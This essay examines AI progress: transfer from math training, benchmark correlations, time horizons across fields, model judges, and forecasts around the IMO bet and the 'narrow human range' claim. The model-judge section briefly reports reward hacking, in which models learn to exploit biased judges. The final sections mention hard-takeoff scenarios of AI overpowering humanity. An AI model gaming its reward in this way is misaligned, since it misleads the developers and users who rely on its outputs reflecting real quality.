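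The warning about scores does carry over. A model's single-attempt score can rise a lot with little or no increase in the range of problems it can solve given many attempts, and on old test sets part of the rise may come from habit or memorization. The base models behind the leading systems could probably already solve many school-level contest problems occasionally. DeepSeek's base model, for example, could solve some AIME problems on a single attempt before any reinforcement learning.

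There is much less reason to think that training only drew out an existing ability when it comes to the hardest problems. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's results at the 2024 IOI, where o3 scored higher with 50 submissions per problem than o1-ioi did with 10,000. The later model could therefore do things that the earlier one couldn't do with far more attempts. But OpenAI has not said whether the two had the same base model, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement.

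The start of the crossing then depends on whether success after many attempts counts. The span of four and a half years, from AlphaCode to the AtCoder finals, already includes such success, because AlphaCode relied on huge numbers of attempts. The span of two years, starting from GPT-4o, includes only what a model could do fairly reliably. Contests are closer to the second standard because they limit or penalize failed submissions, so a program that produces one correct solution among 10,000 can't win unless it can identify that solution.

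A leading company could settle much of this by giving its base model and its finished model thousands of attempts each at a new programming contest, where lucky guesses and leaked problems are not a concern. No such comparison appears to be public.

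## Whether the gains extend beyond contests

A model trained to solve contest problems could get better at other work in two ways. The first is transfer, in which training on some tasks improves performance on others. Habits learned from mathematics, such as checking a result before relying on it, might also help the model answer biology questions or repair software. The second is training the model directly on the other work, which requires some way to reward it for doing that work well.

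How well gains transfer between fields matters for the objection that reasoning models progress quickly only where answers can be checked. If transfer is strong, developers need automatic checks in only a few fields, but if it is weak, every field needs its own training, and fields without a good check could fall far behind. The clearest evidence about transfer comes from small open models, because researchers can choose the training problems.

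### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger Qwen model.

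| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

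Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the imitating copy got worse at several other things, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test, though only slightly on some. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields, though they carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation.

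Huan and colleagues summarise transfer as a ratio. They divide the gain on each test by the starting score, average the results for a group of tests outside mathematics, and divide by the same average for the mathematics tests. On four tests that need little reasoning, the copy trained with reinforcement learning gained 182%, 14%, 9% and 1% relative to its starting scores, an average of 52%. Its average gain on the mathematics tests was 176%, so the ratio is 29%.

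Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from CoQA, where the base model started at 10%. CoQA's questions are about a passage the model is given, so a score that low probably means the base model was failing to answer in the expected form, and it may mainly have learned to do so. The gains in programming (10.9 points) and science (15.1 points) are better evidence. They are substantial for a model trained on neither subject, but much smaller than its 42.7-point gain on AIME 2024.

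Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting because it reinforces text that the model already writes, while imitation trains the model to copy another model's wording. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly made logical connectives such as "But" and "So" more likely. Imitation changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the task.

### Why transfer can go either way

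In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reported a similar experiment on Qwen3 and a second base model, Google's Gemma 3, with less encouraging results. Reinforcement learning improved both models' mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved and the other got worse, despite training on the same problems. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not all of its other results. Training Gemma to imitate solutions made it worse at everything outside mathematics, perhaps because the solutions came from a Qwen model and suited Gemma badly.

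The paper's explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers, and that the new preferences spill over to problems that look similar to the model. In its simplified theory, training on one old problem changes the chance of choosing strategy z on a new problem in this way:

p(z | new) ∝ p₀(z | new) × [p(z | old) / p₀(z | old)]^c

Here p₀ and p are the probabilities before and after training, and c measures how much the model's internal representations of the two problems overlap. With several training problems, each has its own factor.

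Suppose the model initially chooses algebra and exhaustive search equally often on both problems, and training raises algebra's share to 90% on the old one. If c is 0.5, algebra's weight on the new problem is 0.5 × √(0.9/0.5) = 0.67, and the search's is 0.5 × √(0.1/0.5) = 0.22. The model now chooses algebra on the new problem 0.67/(0.67 + 0.22) = 75% of the time. This helps if algebra solves the new problem, but if only the search works, the model's success rate falls from 50% to 25%.

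Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per set of answers before training and 2.66 after, measured on 240 questions, which is some direct evidence for the change in preferences. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) also fits the theory. It compared training examples that shared a topic with the test problems and examples that shared a method of reasoning. The examples with the same method helped more in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points in one experiment and 14.3 in another. These were fine-tuning experiments within mathematics, so they only indirectly support a theory about reinforcement learning across fields.

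Training on other subjects also seems to improve mathematics more than training on mathematics improves other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on each of four subjects in turn, and all four improved its mathematics. Training on other subjects barely changed its logic and puzzle scores. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, and the share of hard olympiad problems it solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

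Results like these are weaker evidence than they seem that contest training makes a model better in general. Even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score, so an improvement after training on something else may only mean that the model already nearly had the ability. It is more informative when mathematics training improves performance on other tasks. In the October 2026 experiment, it raised Qwen's success on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

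### From contest programs to real software

OpenAI reported larger gains for its o-series in tests of software work that resembles a programmer's job more than a contest does. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from software projects. The model writes a patch for each problem, and tests determine whether it works. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 8.6 higher than o1-preview, and o3 22.8 higher than o1. Each model had five tries at a patch.

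On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file programming projects, o1-preview's first-attempt success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. The rate for o1 was another three points higher, at 63.9%.

OpenAI concluded that reasoning skill extends beyond contests. It probably does, but these figures don't show how much of the gain was transfer. o1-preview had no training in running code or editing files, and OpenAI has not said how much software work was in o3's training. DeepSeek-R1, which had little reinforcement learning on software engineering, improved far less on SWE-bench than on AIME. Transfer from contest problems may therefore account for a modest part of o3's improvement, and training closer to the task for the rest. SWE-bench also has automatic tests, so even if the whole gain were transfer, it would not be evidence of progress in domains where answers can't be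 checked.

### One capability or many

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each model's capability with a single number, C. They applied the formula Epoch AI used for mathematics questions to whole benchmarks, so a model scores 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α.

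Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated C, a model's capability, at 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.28 for o1. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 28% for GPT-4o and 75% for o1. If the difficulty were 1, it would predict 96% and 99%, so the same difference in capability would barely affect the scores.

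The index's units are arbitrary because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by choosing one benchmark as a reference. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point rise from 115 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a 15-point rise from 85.

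A single number still explained about 81% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, the median was 0.68, only a little below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

Part of this agreement is due to time. Shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase as children grow up. Newer models likewise tend to be better at everything, so Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from many years will be highly correlated. The correlations don't show whether training on one skill improves another.

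Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

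The article finds a little evidence for the contingent world. A general factor accounts for about half the variation in scores, and the next factor mainly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were unusually good at working as agents and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's known focus. Companies also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if training on mathematics improved everything.

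Researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis that found a single general factor in language models and another that found three. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, which is different from having many abilities. A model could have many skills that its developer trained separately.

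The larger problem, given the objection about checkable domains, is that most of these benchmarks are scored automatically. Even a very strong common factor among them might not be evidence of ability at work that a program can't score.

### How progress differs between fields

METR's time horizons allow a comparison of progress in different fields. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person time h, its chance of completing a task of length t is about

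1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

For METR's software tasks, β is about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete about 35% of tasks that take a person 200 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizons for contest mathematics, science questions, competitive programming and realistic software work ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for using a computer through its graphical interface was 40 to 100 times shorter but was growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months. METR found no field where progress was clearly slowing.

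A field that is 50 times behind needs 5.6 doublings to reach the others' current level, which takes just under two years at four months per doubling. Later results suggest that computer use improved about that fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in November 2026 its model scored 89.3% on part of an updated version of OSWorld, one of the tests METR had used. People had succeeded on about 72% of tasks in the original version. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but models were clearly no longer limited to computer tasks that take people a minute or two.

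Estimates of individual horizons are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times by less than 10%. Errors of that size are too small to explain gaps of 40 to 100 times between fields.

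Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that software tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ very little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some quick growth in time horizons may come from ranges where longer tasks are barely harder.

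All of METR's fields except driving came from benchmarks, whose tasks are nearly always easy to run and score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from real research inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

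Checkability doesn't explain all of that gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models. Programs can usually be tested, so the agents did poorly at what should be one of the more checkable parts of the job.

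### Unfamiliar games and easy questions

A separate worry is that models are good only at the kinds of problem they have practised. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

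Eight months is a very short time for such a rise, and the puzzles are not much like olympiad mathematics. But a program can check whether a puzzle has been solved, so developers could have trained their models on similar puzzles once they had seen the test. The result is good evidence that progress extends beyond contests, but it provides hardly any evidence about work that a program can't check.

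Models can also be less reliable than people at easy tasks with clear answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, collected by starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question.

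That drop is roughly what random errors would produce, since a model that fails 3% of the time at random gets five tries in a row right 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). But 73% of the errors were in visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Having answers that are easy to check is evidently not enough to guarantee human reliability, and the kind of reasoning that wins contests does little to help a model that has misread a picture.

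### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is further removed from contests because its problems require advanced mathematics, but like contest problems, each has a definite answer that a program can check. An OpenAI model scored about 27% in April 2025. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped* that models had reached 94% by September 2026. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems.

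FrontierMath problems, like contest problems, have known answers. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was unproven until 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's model Claude.

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes beyond contest skill. Olympiad organisers choose problems that a gifted student can solve in a few hours with school-level methods, and contestants know that a fairly short solution exists. Nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within reach or what kind of mathematics it would need, and there was no solution for a model to imitate. Reinforcement learning on the problem itself would have been useless at the start, because every attempt would have failed. Claude's ability must have come mainly from work on other problems, so the proof is an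 example of transfer within mathematics to a problem very far removed from those it learned on.

The proof was nonetheless highly checkable because it was written in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used at the olympiad. At 17 million lines, it was too long for anyone to read carefully, but Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker can check only some of the work. Choosing which problem to work on, or which approach deserves a year of effort, depends on judgement. In the work described in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach, at least early on. Later, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

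### Work that people have to judge

The best evidence of progress on work that can't be checked automatically comes from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

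A score of 41.3% is closer to professional level than it sounds. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same projects, their work would presumably match or beat the first freelancer's only about half the time, or somewhat more often if many pairs of results were equally good. The index shows that rapid progress was possible without an easy automatic way to score the work, but not where the improvement came from, since base models and training on practical tasks were improving at the same time.

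Models have done much worse at judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one below it.

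The apparent decline may not be real. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so scores between 40% and 60%, including the best model's original score, are compatible with guessing. It is safer to conclude that the models were clearly worse than people in August and that nobody had detected any improvement by November.

METR found something similar on more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on tasks relevant to AI research. In one task, a model had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the design. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than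 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Besides lacking an automatic check, these tasks have less clear goals and slower feedback than freelance projects. A client's brief describes what the finished work should be, and examples of good work are plentiful. Someone designing a new evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and may not learn for months whether the choice was right. These differences could therefore matter as much as whether a person or a program does the scoring.

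### Written criteria and model judges

Developers can extend reinforcement learning to this kind of work by using another model as a judge. In the simplest version, the judge gives each answer a mark out of ten. This is quick but leaves the standard vague, so many projects now use weighted criteria, as some do for proofs. An answer to a medical question, for example, might gain points for recommending urgent care and lose points for a dangerous dose.

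Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way on medical and science questions. On HealthBench, a test that uses criteria written by doctors, it scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a single overall mark. The advantage was much smaller on science questions with definite answers. Part of the medical gain may reflect the similarity between the training reward and the test, since both reward an answer for meeting listed criteria.

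*Writing-Zero* used comparisons to train a model to write better prose. Its judge writes out principles for the task, then uses them to pick the better of two attempts. This avoids having to decide whether a story deserves seven or eight out of ten. The model improved steadily, and the method was harder to exploit than an ordinary numerical score.

DeepSeek's proof marker has the best result so far of any trained judge, but it had the advantage that mathematicians can agree on which proofs are valid. Such a judge is harder to build where experts disagree.

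The average difference in reward between better and worse answers shrinks as the judge becomes less accurate. If a judge picks the better of two answers with probability q, and the chosen answer earns 1 while the other earns 0, the better answer earns on average q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 more than the other. This difference is 1 with a perfect judge, 0.54 at 77% accuracy, the estimate for people on *TASTE*, and 0.2 at 60%.

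If the errors are random, averaging over more comparisons can make up for them. The number needed is proportional to 1/(2q − 1)², where q is the probability that the judge is right. A judge that is right 77% of the time needs about 3.4 times as many comparisons as a perfect judge, and one that is right 60% of the time needs 25 times as many. This would be difficult but possible for short answers, and infeasible for projects that take weeks.

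Random errors are also less harmful than systematic ones. If a judge consistently prefers long or confident answers, the model learns to write them, and more comparisons reinforce the mistake. DeepSeek had already run into this kind of reward hacking when it trained R1 to be generally helpful.

Different ways of judging the same work can also produce different rankings. In Anthropic's results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Claude Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the written criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo rating, 1800 against 1785. The difference in rating is small, but a developer who trained a model only on the criteria could easily miss some of what raises the Elo rating.

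### Slower crossing and no crossing

The claim that AI has advanced only in checkable domains is too strong. On the Remote Labor Index, where people score AI's work on freelance projects, the best result rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Parts of these projects are easy to check, such as whether a file opens or a program runs, so one could defend the claim by calling the projects checkable. But checkability would then be a matter of degree, and much paid work is about as checkable.

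A more defensible version is that progress is faster where results can be checked quickly and easily. Epoch AI similarly cautioned that its evidence for an acceleration in AI progress came mostly from mathematics and programming. Self-driving also fits, because measuring a car's safety reliably takes a great many miles of driving. Computer use fits less well, since it was about two years behind other fields in 2025 despite having automatic tests. METR suggested that poor tools for controlling the mouse might be part of the reason.

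A lag of this kind delays AI's crossing of the human range but doesn't prevent it. If AI were never going to cross the range in some field, scores there should stay flat through several generations of models while scores elsewhere rise. Research judgement comes closest to this pattern, but the evidence covers too short a period. The two rounds of *TASTE* were three months apart, and the test is too small to detect an improvement of a few points. METR's result for designing evaluations uses a high bar, usefulness to METR's own staff, so models could improve a good deal without clearing it.

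These tests do establish that models had not reached the level of human experts at this kind of judgement by November 2026, when a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Practice inside the companies was consistent with that. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

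## What the crossing says about the narrow-range claim: forecasts and arguments

Anyone can fit an explanation to the contest results afterwards, so forecasts written beforehand are better evidence of whose picture of AI progress was right. Yudkowsky made one in November 2021 while arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to advance more gradually. They looked for an event on which their probabilities differed and settled on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

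### The bet on IMO gold

Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The stake was credibility as a forecaster, and Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal within the students' time limits at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability of this at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

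Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. He specified in advance that this meant Problem 6, or Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

Christiano thought gold was likelier because four complete solutions are sometimes enough for it, and an AI would have four chances to get a convenient set of problems. A reader who had been on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest often considered harder than the IMO, thought Christiano's two probabilities were still too close together. Some geometry problems and equations can be solved by long calculations that no student has time for. The reader wrote that on a set like the one from 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points with no hope of solving the hard combinatorics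 problem.

The systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did score 35 in July 2025 and fail the hard combinatorics problem, though they used general reasoning in prose. Christiano conceded. He and Yudkowsky had described different deadlines, but the difference didn't affect the outcome. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano, in a comment on the forecasting site Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, wanted to count only an AI built before that year's olympiad.

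The outcome to which Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen. Under his rule, the problem that counted in 2025 was Problem 6, which neither system solved. In 2024 it was Problem 3, because Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, and Google's systems didn't solve Problem 3 either. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 that year, but its solution wouldn't have counted even if it had come within the time limit.

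Solving five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't tell us much about how fast AI was improving. Epoch AI pointed out that Problem 6 was one of only three problems since 2000 with such a high difficulty rating. The other five problems that year were easy to medium by olympiad standards, so solving them was an incremental gain. Missing Problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

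### How much one won bet can prove

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability p₁ gains log₂(p₁/p₂) bits of credit over one who gave it p₂. Each bit doubles the odds that the first forecaster has the better model. Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit over Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit.

Someone who had trusted the two men equally should therefore favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's picture a 20% chance should raise it to 33%. Three independent wins of this size would move even odds to 8 to 1, but there was only one, and Yudkowsky had thought he would probably lose it.

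Even one bit may be too large an update. A reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. He had said beforehand that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities) from 30% to 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds.

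He also said he thought the bet was a weak test of their deeper disagreement, because it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate and had attracted little money, he said, so a sudden success there would not refute his view that progress is continuous in crowded and valuable fields.

Another problem with using the bet to support the narrow-range claim is that the bet concerned only when AI would reach gold-medal level, while the crossing time also depends on when AI entered the human range. A forecaster who thought the range was very wide but expected very rapid investment could have given AI a 50% chance of gold and made a more accurate forecast than both men.

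Yudkowsky had proposed other events that he thought likelier in Christiano's picture than in his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world, and developers spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth but didn't expect a $10 trillion training run before society had to face the risk of misaligned AI. Neither event has happened, so they aren't yet evidence for either view. In 2025, someone who had reread part of their discussion thought Christiano looked slightly better overall, because he had predicted smoother improvement in programming, and more revenue and investment before AI became fully general.

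### How other forecasters did

Christiano's forecast was fairly typical of people who knew the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning IMO gold by 2025. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other kinds of questions, gave it 2.3%. By the same formula, Yudkowsky gained 0.9 bits over the experts and 2.8 over the superforecasters.

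The tournament also asked about three tests of language models. Across those and the IMO, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, which is a reason not to treat Yudkowsky's success in forecasting the IMO result as support for his wider views.

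More recent forecasts had the same fault. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
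| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The 2054 forecast comes from a December 2024 survey, which gave as its example solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd counts OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 as meeting this standard. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

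Todd attributes his errors partly to the trend he used. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misread benchmark scores. If a test follows the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI uses, equal gains in ability produce equal changes in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71, nearly as much as the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20.

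These mistakes were about the speed of progress, and they are weak evidence about the width of the human range. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is unrelated to that range. But most correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

Some people did expect too much. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, was also a little too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised this to about 75% in July. Even this scenario, which most people considered extreme, shows AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Yudkowsky had once expected that step to take weeks or hours.

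### What Yudkowsky conceded in August 2025

A few weeks after the 2025 IMO, Yudkowsky replied to a post on X that called the chart "completely wrong". He conceded that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism. In his defence, he cited the bet and wrote that this was less than 7% of the distance in AI's 75-year journey. He added that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1.

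Seven percent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, which is close to the five years between Codex and OpenAI's win at AtCoder. But if the crossing began with GPT-4o, 15 months had passed when Yudkowsky wrote, or under 2% of AI's history. The time from GPT-4o to the AtCoder win is 3%. By the same measure, the crossing in chess took up 65%.

The human range looks narrower when measured by the share of calendar time AI took to cross it than by the share of resources used. Epoch AI estimates that the computation in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, or about a thousandfold in five years. If growth had always been that fast, the last five years would account for 99.9% of all the computation ever used in such runs.

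Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, welcomed the concession. He had considered the claim the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his circle being badly wrong about AI, and thought they had never publicly reckoned with it. This confused another participant, who read the 2008 post as saying that we can infer little about how much intelligence is possible from the differences we are used to, and who saw nothing in recent AI that contradicts that.

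Shlegeris accepted the correction. He had taken the post to be about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next, and he agreed with its actual point about how much room there is above human intelligence. Yudkowsky then told him that he did not need to retract anything, because the mistake Yudkowsky had meant to admit was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

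Yudkowsky gave up a forecast of a very fast crossing but kept the claim that far greater intelligence is possible. He also did not withdraw the argument about similar brains. In *My Childhood Role Model*, that argument is about "brain-design-distance", which is different from how long AI developers will need. Most of the arguments that followed were attempts to explain why the forecast failed without giving up the view behind it.

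### Fast compared with what?

Some thought Yudkowsky had conceded too early. One defender wrote that the best language models had barely reasoned until December 2024, that everyone had been saying they never could, and that two of them had won IMO gold eight months later. The defender added that AI might reach Einstein's level within a couple of years, in which case the chart would seem to have aged very well.

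The starting date is wrong, because o1 was already solving about 11 of the 15 AIME problems in September 2024. People's comments about the models are also a poor guide to when the climb began, since base models could solve some contest problems before any reinforcement learning. The IMO result came 14 months after GPT-4o, which is still quick. The prediction has held up better than the argument for it. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 15 months after the exchange, and it is hard to think of a more Einstein-like result in mathematics.

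If two or three years counts as a "fast" crossing, progress in mathematics now supports the narrow-range claim fairly well. The claim would look weaker if models took another decade to cross the human range in fields such as research judgement, where they were still below experts in late 2026.

But people at the time meant something much faster. One former employee of MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered him claiming that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The former employee thought that many of the predictions people around MIRI were making depended on that speed. Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January that has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February and begun building a ring around the sun. In programming, AI took about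 54 months, from AlphaCode to AtCoder, to go only from the level of a typical competitor to that of the best.

A defender can answer that this scenario was about an AI that improves itself, and that people built all the systems in the contests. On this view, the fast part hasn't started. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and neither doubling has occurred.

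That answer is a fair defence of the takeoff scenario, but it limits the chart to that scenario. If the fast crossing applies only to self-improving AI, the similarity of human brains was never a reason to expect ordinary development to be fast. The restricted forecast can be tested once AI does most AI research itself. It will have failed if AI still takes years to go from poor to expert in the fields where it lags.

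### Imitating people

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thought the slow passage through the human range reflected how language models learn. They rose very quickly to a roughly human level because they learn to predict human writing, but after that, progress depended on better data. Developers can collect ordinary people's writing from the internet, but nobody has as much text that shows how the cleverest people think. On this account, the human range may be as narrow as Yudkowsky said, and a different kind of AI would cross it quickly.

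Go is a good precedent. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, went from a strong human level to surpassing the best players in about a day of training. Yet Go programs as a whole had taken decades to cross the human range, and almost all of that time went into finding the right method and building fast enough computers.

Ruthenis made a similar distinction. A single training run takes a language model from random numbers to something like human ability in months, but each step beyond that had needed new research by people. The old takeoff scenario assumed that one process would go from nothing to superintelligence without a break.

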